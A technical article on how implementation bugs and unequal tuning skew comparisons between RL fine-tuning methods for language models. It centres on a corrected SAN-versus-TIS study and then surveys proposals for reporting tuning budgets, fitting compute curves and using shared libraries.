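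The "PPO" arm was therefore GRPO with no correction for stale data. This fault did not affect TIS, which takes its weights from the sampler's recorded probabilities. When Pan ran TIS at an interval of 96, it scored 76.4%, 78.1% and 78.5%, while SAN+ scored 77.3%, 75.2% and 77.2%. On average, SAN+ trailed TIS by 1 point, after leading the faulty baseline by 60. The corrected results don't include PPO with its ratio computed against the sampler's probabilities, so its performance is unknown.

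Recomputing the old policy is legitimate if a separate weight corrects for the gap between it and the sampler. *Rollout Correction* (Li, 2025), part of verl's documentation, says that many implementations ignore this gap. It credits Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance with identifying the mistake after their own GRPO runs suddenly collapsed and the usual fixes failed. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026) points out that an asynchronous system may not have kept the policy version it needs to compute the right probabilities for a clean correction.

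### A data seed that TIS never received

The data seed sets the order of the training problems in a run. Pan's launch script added the seed to a list of extra settings, but when importance sampling was switched on, a later line replaced the whole list, including the seed. The three TIS runs therefore all used the default order, even though they had different seed labels.

Their scores still differed a little because the sampler chose tokens at random, so the log looked like ordinary results from three seeds. Pan reran the two affected runs with the intended seeds.

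| Data order, refresh interval 64 | TIS, first report | TIS, corrected | SAN | SAN minus corrected TIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.3% | 76.3% | 80.5% | +4.2 |
| Seed 43 | 77.6% | 78.5% | 80.6% | +2.1 |
| Seed 44 | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.7% | −2.1 |

SAN's mean lead fell from 3.0 points to 1.4, with a standard error of about 1.9, and the two groups of runs were no longer cleanly separated. The script had counted the default order three times, and that order happened to go badly for TIS. The same bug would have favoured TIS if the default order had gone well for it.

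### A queue that reused its first batch

The single-GPU trainer simulated staleness with a queue. Each update added a new batch to the queue and trained on the oldest one. The trainer removed no batches until the queue held 33, so the first 33 updates all trained on the same 48 responses. A run of 100 updates used only 68 different batches.

Pan had logged the age of each batch but not which batch it was. The age rose from 0 to 32 and stayed there, as designed.

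He replaced the queue with one that generates 33 batches before training starts, which keeps the same ages without repetition. TIS then learned steadily, and its reward over the last ten updates was 0.70, up from 0.00 with the old queue. SAN's results barely changed. Its three original runs had ended at 0.86, 0.73 and 0.78, and two new ones both ended at 0.83.

Pan attributes the difference to the TIS weights, which depend on how far the learner has moved from the sampler, whereas SAN does not use the sampler's probabilities. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that repetition caused the collapse, not how. The cause was harder to guess because the reward fell after update 50, well after the repetition had stopped.

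### Losses that differed from their equations

Pan's draft described SAN+ and SANref as differing from SAN only in what each token's surprisal is compared with, but the code also changed what the loss was divided by. In the four-token example, if the reference model gives no token a surprisal above 1, SAN+ has the same token weights as SAN. However, the code divides the loss by 4.0 instead of the 2.0 in the written equation, which halves the response's effect on the update.

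The code had produced the reported scores, so they stayed the same, but their interpretation changed because any difference between SAN and its variants could come from either alteration. A short training run would not have revealed the problem, since both versions train normally.

### The corrected comparison

The table gives averages over seeds. The verl rows show accuracy on the test problems, and the last row shows the mean reward over the final ten updates.

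| Setting | Baseline before | Baseline after | SAN arm before | SAN arm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl, interval 64 | 77.0% (TIS) | 78.5% (TIS) | 79.9% (SAN) | 79.9% (SAN) |
| verl, interval 96 | 16.4% (PPO, inactive clip) | 77.7% (TIS) | 76.6% (SAN+) | 76.6% (SAN+) |
| Single-GPU trainer | 0.00 (TIS) | 0.70 (TIS) | 0.79 (SAN) | 0.83 (SAN) |

On 256 held-out problems, the trainer's TIS models scored 68.4% and 67.2%, and its SAN models scored 75.4% and 77.0%, so SAN kept a lead of 7 to 10 points. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 4 points, or somewhat less because both models answered the same problems, so the lead is probably real but its size is uncertain.

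Part of the benefit of the token weights may also come from step size. The trainer shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit. A simplified SAN exceeded that limit on about 95 of 100 updates without token weights and on 12 to 19 with them. When Pan forced every gradient to the same size, the benefit of the weights fell from 5.9 points to 2.0 with one seed and from 7.4 to 6.3 with the other. A different learning rate might therefore have closed part of the gap for a method without those weights.

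The learning rate mattered on verl too. When Pan doubled it at an interval of 96, TIS scored 83.7% and SAN+ 73.3%, though with only one seed. SAN was ahead in the trainer, which used an even higher rate. The two programs also differ in their KL penalty, batch size, staleness pattern and generation software, and Pan says finding the source of SAN's margin would require varying these separately.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Its corrected results cover one 1.5-billion-parameter model, one dataset of school mathematics and two or three seeds per method, so they are weak evidence about whether SAN or TIS is better in general. They are much stronger evidence that the faults affected the original comparison, because the same methods gave very different results once the code was fixed. The corrections also weakened the case for the author's own method, so he had little to gain from exaggerating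 them.

### Seven checks

Pan turned the experience into a checklist. He ties only the first four checks to particular faults, so the rest of the right-hand column goes beyond his account.

| Check | Fault it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Log the ratio between the learner and the policy that generated the data | The inactive clip |
| Print the full settings each run received, and compare the first prompts in each arm | The missing data seed |
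| Log which batch each update uses, as well as its age | The repeated batch |
| Compute each loss and its gradient on a fixed input, and compare them with the written equation | The wrong divisors |
| Find out where each baseline becomes unstable before comparing it with anything | None directly, but the collapses of PPO and TIS would have called for an explanation |
| Report the difference between methods separately for each seed | None by itself |
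| Read the code and logs against every claim in the paper | All four |

Reporting differences by seed would not have exposed the seed bug, because the labels were wrong, so the pairs would have been wrong too. This reporting becomes useful once the settings have been checked. The first four checks are quick, but each was written for a fault Pan already knew about, so a different bug could pass all of them. Reading everything line by line is the slowest check but the most general, and it is how he found all four faults.

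### Why baseline faults survive

The missing seed and the inactive clip affected only the baselines. Both methods used the queue, but only TIS collapsed. SAN's own variants had one fault but still scored well.

This pattern can be expected even from a careful researcher. An inventor whose new method scores zero looks for a bug, but may take a zero from the baseline as confirmation that the new method was needed. Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*, calls this asymmetric attention and describes a study of three molecular-biology laboratories. The scientists blamed the way the experiment had been run for 88% of the results that contradicted their expectations, but gave expected results little or no scrutiny. Nuzzo also cites an analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, in which more than 90% of the p-value mistakes that changed whether a result was significant favoured the researchers'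 expectations.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much unequal debugging can matter. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a team implements both with equal care, so each implementation has a 20% chance of containing a serious bug. The team then finds 90% of the bugs in its own method but only 30% of those in the baseline. After debugging, the new method has a 2% chance of still being broken and the baseline has a 14% chance. The new method therefore wins because of a bug in the baseline 13.7% of the time and loses because of its own bug 1.7% of the time.

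Inventors know their own algorithm better than the baselines, which adds to the imbalance. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this the "designer's curse". A failure is also harder to establish than a success, because one working configuration proves that a method can work, but a baseline's failure could always be due to a setting nobody tried.

Pan's original results gave reason to doubt that a general weakness in TIS caused the collapse, which occurred with only one model and training setup. With the same faulty queue, TIS reached rewards of 0.57 to 0.82 on three other models and was sometimes ahead of SAN in individual runs.

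Other recent papers also report baselines weakened by bugs. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces a weak supervised fine-tuning baseline to two bugs in the OpenRLHF library. It reports that fixing both raised the baseline's average score from 48.3 to 54.0. Most of the gain came from fixing the bug that gave the optimiser only part of each batch's gradient. In robotics, *Faster and Better?* (2026) found benchmark bugs that had held a baseline to a 0.4% success rate on one set of tasks. Fixing them raised the rate to 53.2% and moved the baseline from last place to first.

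A bug can also produce a difference with a tiny p-value without causing a crash or error message. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes one such bug, a limit on output length that mainly discarded work from one arm of an experiment. We can't tell from these cases how common such bugs are, because people tend to write up the ones that changed a result.

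## Proposals for reporting tuning effort and sharing reference code

Pan found the faults in his own comparison because he had the launch scripts and the logs. Readers of a paper usually have neither, so they can't tell whether a baseline lost because of its algorithm or because of the work that went into it. Researchers have proposed that authors report more about how they got each score, or that everyone train with the same code. Most of the reporting proposals take little effort and would have exposed many of the faults described so far. Shared code removes some differences between the arms of a comparison but makes others harder to see.

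### Search space and budget

The most direct proposal is to report, for each algorithm, which settings the team searched, the range searched for each, and the number of trials. Readers could then see if a baseline got only one trial, or if a search missed the values that work. Meng and colleagues published their grids for SimPO and DPO, so we know that SimPO got the larger search. If authors also publish the score of every trial, readers can work out the expected validation performance for any smaller number of trials.

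Reporting the number of tuning trials takes a few lines if the team kept a log, but without one the number may be impossible to reconstruct afterwards. A count of trials also leaves out hand tuning and settings copied from earlier work, so authors would have to describe those separately.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives rules for hyperparameter search. At a minimum, each algorithm should get the same number of configurations. For example, if one algorithm has one hyperparameter and another has two, testing six values for the first matches a three-by-two grid for the second. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, researchers should extend the range. They should then rerun the best configuration with new seeds and report only those runs, so that lucky seeds in the search don't inflate the reported results.

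Rerunning only the winning configuration doesn't show whether the search picked the right one, so a more thorough version runs every configuration with $N$ seeds. It then draws $N$ runs with replacement from each configuration, averages each set and records the best average. Repeating the draw many times shows how much the tuned score depends on luck in the search. With 12 configurations and 10 seeds, this takes 120 training runs per method, far too many for most RLHF projects. The best average also still rises with the number of configurations, so both methods need the same number.

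Pairing the seeds is a cheaper way to get more precision. If $A$ and $B$ are the scores of the two methods with the same seed, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If both scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.0 points instead of the 2.8 for uncorrelated scores, so the team needs half as many seeds. In RLHF, the arms can use the same prompt order, but their policies soon generate different responses, so the correlation may be much lower.

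### Intervals, versions and checklists

In 2021 Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues proposed interval estimates for reinforcement learning scores from a handful of runs. They summarize scores with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the runs and averages the rest. To get an interval, the analyst resamples the runs within each task many times and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting means. Castro, a co-author, compared two game-playing algorithms this way with five seeds each and found that their ranking depended on which games he included.

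An interval would expose a lead that comes from one lucky seed, but not unequal tuning, because a poorly tuned baseline can score consistently badly. The interquartile mean can also hide fragility. If two runs in ten collapse, both fall in the quarter that the calculation drops, so the method may look as good as one that never fails. Papers on PPO and GRPO should therefore also report the number of collapsed runs. This reporting requires several full training runs per arm, and with only three seeds, each task can be resampled in just ten different ways, so the interval is rough.

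Castro's own recommendations concern the gap between an algorithm's formula and its code. He advises authors to release their code, name the library versions, list every hyperparameter and state how long training ran. He also advises them to tune on one set of tasks, compare on another, and report each task separately. For RLHF this would mean stating, for example, whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss, how the code averages over tokens, and which policy's probabilities are in the denominator of $\rho_t$. Reporting these details takes an appendix and an exported settings file. Having to state the denominator might have led Pan to notice that his clip was inactive.

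Conference checklists make some of this reporting routine. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to answer whether they state their hyperparameters and how they chose them, report error bars and disclose their compute. The answers cover the paper as a whole, so a team that gave its own method 20 trials and the baseline only one could truthfully answer yes to every question. Asking for the number of trials given to each method would reveal the difference and add almost no work.

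*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes publishing a "rollout card" that contains the full record of each test episode, including failures, along with the rule used to turn those records into a score and a list of what that rule ignored. Regrading stored outputs under different rules changed scores by up to 20.9 percentage points and reversed some rankings of leading models.

Rollout cards would make badly measured baselines much easier to find. Anyone could count how many of an untrained model's answers were marked wrong only because of their format. Regrading can't fix a bad prompt or temperature, though, because the model would have to answer again. The main drawbacks are storage and, for some data, privacy or licensing problems. These records complement the seven checks on training code and the earlier cases' advice on seeds and sampling settings, which mostly concern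 how a team runs its experiments.

### Comparing curves instead of scores

A single pair of scores also hides how the ranking changes with the length of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, propose fitting a curve to each method's progress and comparing the curves. They measure compute $C$ in GPU-hours, and performance as the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training:

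$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

The pass rate starts at $R_0$ and approaches the ceiling $A$ as compute $C$ grows. A run has made half of its gain when $C=C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, for example, a run has made 90% of its gain at $C=3C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. The ceiling describes how good a method can get with unlimited compute, while $B$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ describe how efficiently it gets there.

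A method with a lower ceiling can therefore lead for a long time. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with their recipe, ScaleRL, at two batch sizes. With 768 responses per batch, the fitted values were $A=0.610$, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}=2{,}542$ and $B=1.92$. With 2,048 prompts per batch, they were $A=0.645$, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}=10{,}909$ and $B=1.70$. The table shows the pass rates these curves give, assuming both start at $R_0=0.2$.

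| GPU-hours | Smaller batch | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.489 | 0.268 |
| 16,000 | 0.598 | 0.492 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.614 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.635 |

The curves cross at about 45,000 GPU-hours, and the crossing stays between 38,000 and 57,000 for any $R_0$ from 0 to 0.3. A team that stopped at 16,000 would have picked the smaller batch, which was well ahead at that point. The ceilings differ by 0.035, more than the 0.02 error margin that Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. Both arms use the same algorithm, so the reversal comes entirely from batch size.

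Fitted curves would show when a comparison ended too early, but they don't remove the effect of implementation effort, because effort also changes the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers reduces the mismatch between generation and training software, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A team without this fix could have fitted a smooth curve and reported 0.52 as the algorithm's limit.

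The ranking of two losses by their ceilings also depended on the code around them. In Khatri and colleagues' basic setup, CISPO, which caps importance weights much as TIS does, had a far higher ceiling than DAPO's loss. But when they put DAPO's loss into the finished ScaleRL recipe, its ceiling was about the same as CISPO's, and it was only less efficient ($B=1.77$, compared with 2.01 for CISPO). DAPO's ceiling also varied with its upper clipping limit, while CISPO's results hardly changed across the limits they tried. This makes CISPO easier to tune, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a weaker one than a higher ceiling would be.

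ScaleRL beat its developers' own versions of four published recipes, including DAPO and DeepSeek's GRPO. The developers put some effort into these recipes, trying several clipping limits for DAPO and giving it a larger batch to make up for a sampling step they had left out. But ScaleRL still had the advantage, because they had chosen each of its parts through experiments in the same code and on the same kind of problem.

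The method also takes a great deal of compute. On the team's 80 GPUs, a short run took about two days (3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours) and a longer one took about eight days (16,000 GPU-hours). The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

Shorter runs can't replace these reliably. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the curve for the larger batch had covered only 15% of its total gain, so many different ceilings would have fitted the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most training with limited compute ends long before the plateau, and describes a simpler curve for such cases:

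$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log(C/C_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The logarithmic fit's predictions were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics and noisier for coding and planning. That range is enough to check whether an algorithm's lead would hold in a run twice as long. The fit can't estimate a performance ceiling, because a logarithm never levels off.

### What shared code equalises

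The other remedy is to run both methods in one codebase. The main open libraries are TRL (Hugging Face), OpenRLHF, verl and Open Instruct (Allen Institute for AI). Two methods in the same library usually load data, generate responses and compute rewards in the same way. *ANO* (2026) goes further in its experiments on games and simulated robots, giving all five algorithms the same network, data pipeline, advantage estimator and evaluation.

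A comparison can be unfair even when both algorithms use identical settings. PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ did much worse than GRPO in DeepSeek's test, and using the same library for both would not have changed the result.

A reference implementation comes with a known score to aim for, which a library normally lacks. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, by Huang and colleagues, provides a reference implementation of PPO for summarizing Reddit posts, so a team can run its own PPO on that task and compare scores. The check works only for similar models and data, but it would catch a badly broken PPO before anyone compared it with a new method.

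### One algorithm in several libraries

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compares five implementations of PPO on Atari games and shows how much the choice of library can matter. The table gives average scores for four of the games.

| Game | RLlib | Tianshou | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | OpenAI Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
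| Breakout | 1.9 | 20.4 | 418.4 | 410.6 | 407.2 |
| Boxing | 1.9 | 89.6 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| Bank Heist | 38.1 | 30.1 | 700.3 | 1,124.4 | 1,002.5 |
| Bowling | 23.8 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 49.4 |

A researcher who used RLlib's PPO as a baseline could have beaten it on Breakout with almost any working method. The three libraries on the right have similar scores on Breakout and Boxing, but CleanRL scores 61% higher than Stable Baselines3 on Bank Heist.

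Some of the gaps may come from measurement rather than training. Atari programs often cap each reward at 1, and a bowling game has ten frames, so Tianshou's score of exactly 10.0 is what capped rewards would give if every frame scored. Libraries also define the games differently. Castro notes that CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end an episode by default when the player loses a life, while two other libraries don't, and that this option can change scores a lot.

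There is less evidence for language-model libraries, and most of it doesn't concern the quality of the trained model. Masters and colleagues list a 3.1-fold difference in running time between an optimised version of TRL and OpenRLHF for GRPO on GSM8K, on matched hardware. With the same compute, a team using the faster library could run about 20 trials in the time a team using the slower one needs for six.

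They also found that libraries handle errors differently. When a reward function crashes, the Verifiers library records a reward of zero, while TRL's GRPO code records a missing value. Suppose three of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the reward function crashes on the fourth. With a zero, GRPO gives the fourth response an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58. If the code leaves the missing value out, the remaining rewards are equal and the group has no effect on training.

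### What shared code can't equalise

A library's defaults may suit one method better than another, and they change over time. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traces the history of seven libraries. TRL made token-level averaging the default for GRPO's loss in August 2025. It also sets the KL coefficient to zero by default and applies truncated importance sampling when the user turns on vLLM, a program for fast generation. "GRPO in TRL with default settings" therefore means different algorithms depending on the date.

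Even a complete settings file may not be enough to repeat a run. In 2026 Nvidia's NeMo-RL library changed how it computes the gradient of the KL penalty, which affected every run that used the penalty. A year earlier a developer had added the same correction as an option and withdrawn it because experiments showed no gain. Authors should therefore also name the exact library version.

Bugs in shared code reach every user. The two OpenRLHF bugs that weakened a supervised fine-tuning baseline could have done so in many papers at once, and those papers would have seemed to confirm one another. A shared bug can also hurt one side of a comparison more than the other. For instance, the rounding error in Hugging Face's code damaged RLOO's gradient far more than PPO's.

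Most new methods are not added to a shared library. Pan counted 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general training method, and the seven libraries had added 37 of these methods by October 2026. Researchers can still build the other methods on a library, but each method then exists only in their own modified copy, which nobody else maintains or tests.

Inclusion in a library doesn't guarantee that a method trains well either. Pan examined 88 accepted code contributions that added recent methods. Only 26 showed training results in the public discussion, and maintainers accepted 41 with a concern still open. Some maintainers may have run tests privately, but a user still shouldn't assume that a library's version of an algorithm reproduces the results in its paper.

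### How much papers disclose

Few studies have counted what papers in this area report, and the available counts measure only related practices. Pan coded 181 papers from 2025 on general training methods; libraries had included the methods from 31 of them. In both groups, 44% of papers linked to training code in their first version. Of the included papers, 19% reported their compute, compared with 29% of the others.

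Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular training and evaluation repositories, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score.

None of these counts covers how many papers state the tuning budget of their baselines, but they make it likely that few do, since a link to code and a figure for total compute are easier to provide than a record of every trial. Papers that disclose less aren't necessarily less fair, but their readers can't tell whether the comparison was careful.

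### The cost to small laboratories

Small laboratories can reasonably object that they can't afford all this. Ivison and colleagues reported that a PPO run took about 60 hours and a DPO run about 9. On the same hardware, trying 12 configurations of each with three seeds would take about 90 days for PPO and two weeks for DPO. If conferences demanded that much, only large companies, which have their own preferred algorithms, could publish comparisons.

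The objection applies to repeated runs and long training curves, but hardly to disclosing tuning effort. A sentence such as "we ran PPO once with the library's defaults" requires no extra experiments and helps readers judge how much to discount the result.

There are also cheaper ways to make the comparison itself fairer:

- A team can search with one seed and repeat only the winner. Twelve trials and three final runs would take PPO 38 days instead of 90, though the search is then more likely to pick a lucky configuration.
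- It can repeat runs on a smaller model. *HyperEyes* (2026) presents search agents with 30 and 235 billion parameters, and reports three seeds for the reinforcement learning stage of the smaller one. The score in its main results still comes from a single seed, and the spread for a small model may not apply to a large one.
- It can handicap its own method, for example with a smaller network, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests. A win is then more convincing, but a loss says little.
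- It can use a task on which the baseline's inventors reported good results, and copy their settings. The inventors had every reason to tune their method well there.
- It can compare with fewer methods. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and correcting for this requires more runs. A comparison with the closest existing method is often more informative than a long table of weak baselines.

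The last option would also change what authors can claim. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a paper on a new algorithm doesn't have to include a general ranking, and that separate benchmark studies can do this resource-intensive work. A small team can then show that its method fixes a specific problem in PPO without claiming that it beats PPO everywhere.

### A model disclosure

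The table below is an invented example of how a paper comparing PPO and DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model could report its tuning. Scores are win rates against a fixed opponent, and each run uses 8 GPUs.

| Item | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Code | TRL, exact version given, one local fix | TRL, same version, no changes |
| Starting model | Shared SFT model | Shared SFT model |
| Data | Reward model trained on 60,000 pairs; same prompts for sampling | Same 60,000 pairs |
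| Learning rates searched | 0.0000003, 0.000001, 0.000003 | 0.0000003, 0.0000005, 0.000001 |
| KL coefficients searched | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.1; then 0.003, because 0.01 had been best |
| Other settings searched | $\lambda$ of 0.95 and 1 | None |
| Settings copied | Clip of 0.2 and batch of 512, from earlier papers | Batch of 128, from an earlier paper |
| Trials | 12, drawn at random from 18 configurations | 12, covering all configurations |
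| Collapsed trials | 3 | 0 |
| Work before the search | Three weeks; fixed a reward placed on a padding token | Two days; no bugs found |
| Compute for the search | 5,840 GPU-hours, including 80 for the reward model | 864 GPU-hours |
| Selection | Best of 5 checkpoints per trial on 500 validation prompts | Same |
| Chosen settings | Learning rate 0.000001, KL coefficient 0.03, $\lambda=1$ | Learning rate 0.0000005, KL coefficient 0.01 |
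| Best validation score | 59.0% | 57.4% |
| Expected best validation score for about 1,000 GPU-hours | 55.5% (2 trials) | 57.4% (12 trials) |
| Final score, 5 new seeds, 1,000 new prompts | 58.1% (standard deviation 1.5) | 56.9% (standard deviation 0.9) |

PPO finishes 1.2 points ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 3.1, so these runs don't establish which method is better after a full search. For a team with about 1,000 GPU-hours, DPO is the better choice by roughly 2 points. The row on earlier work lists three weeks for PPO and two days for DPO, so even if PPO's small lead is real, three weeks of work on DPO might have closed the gap.
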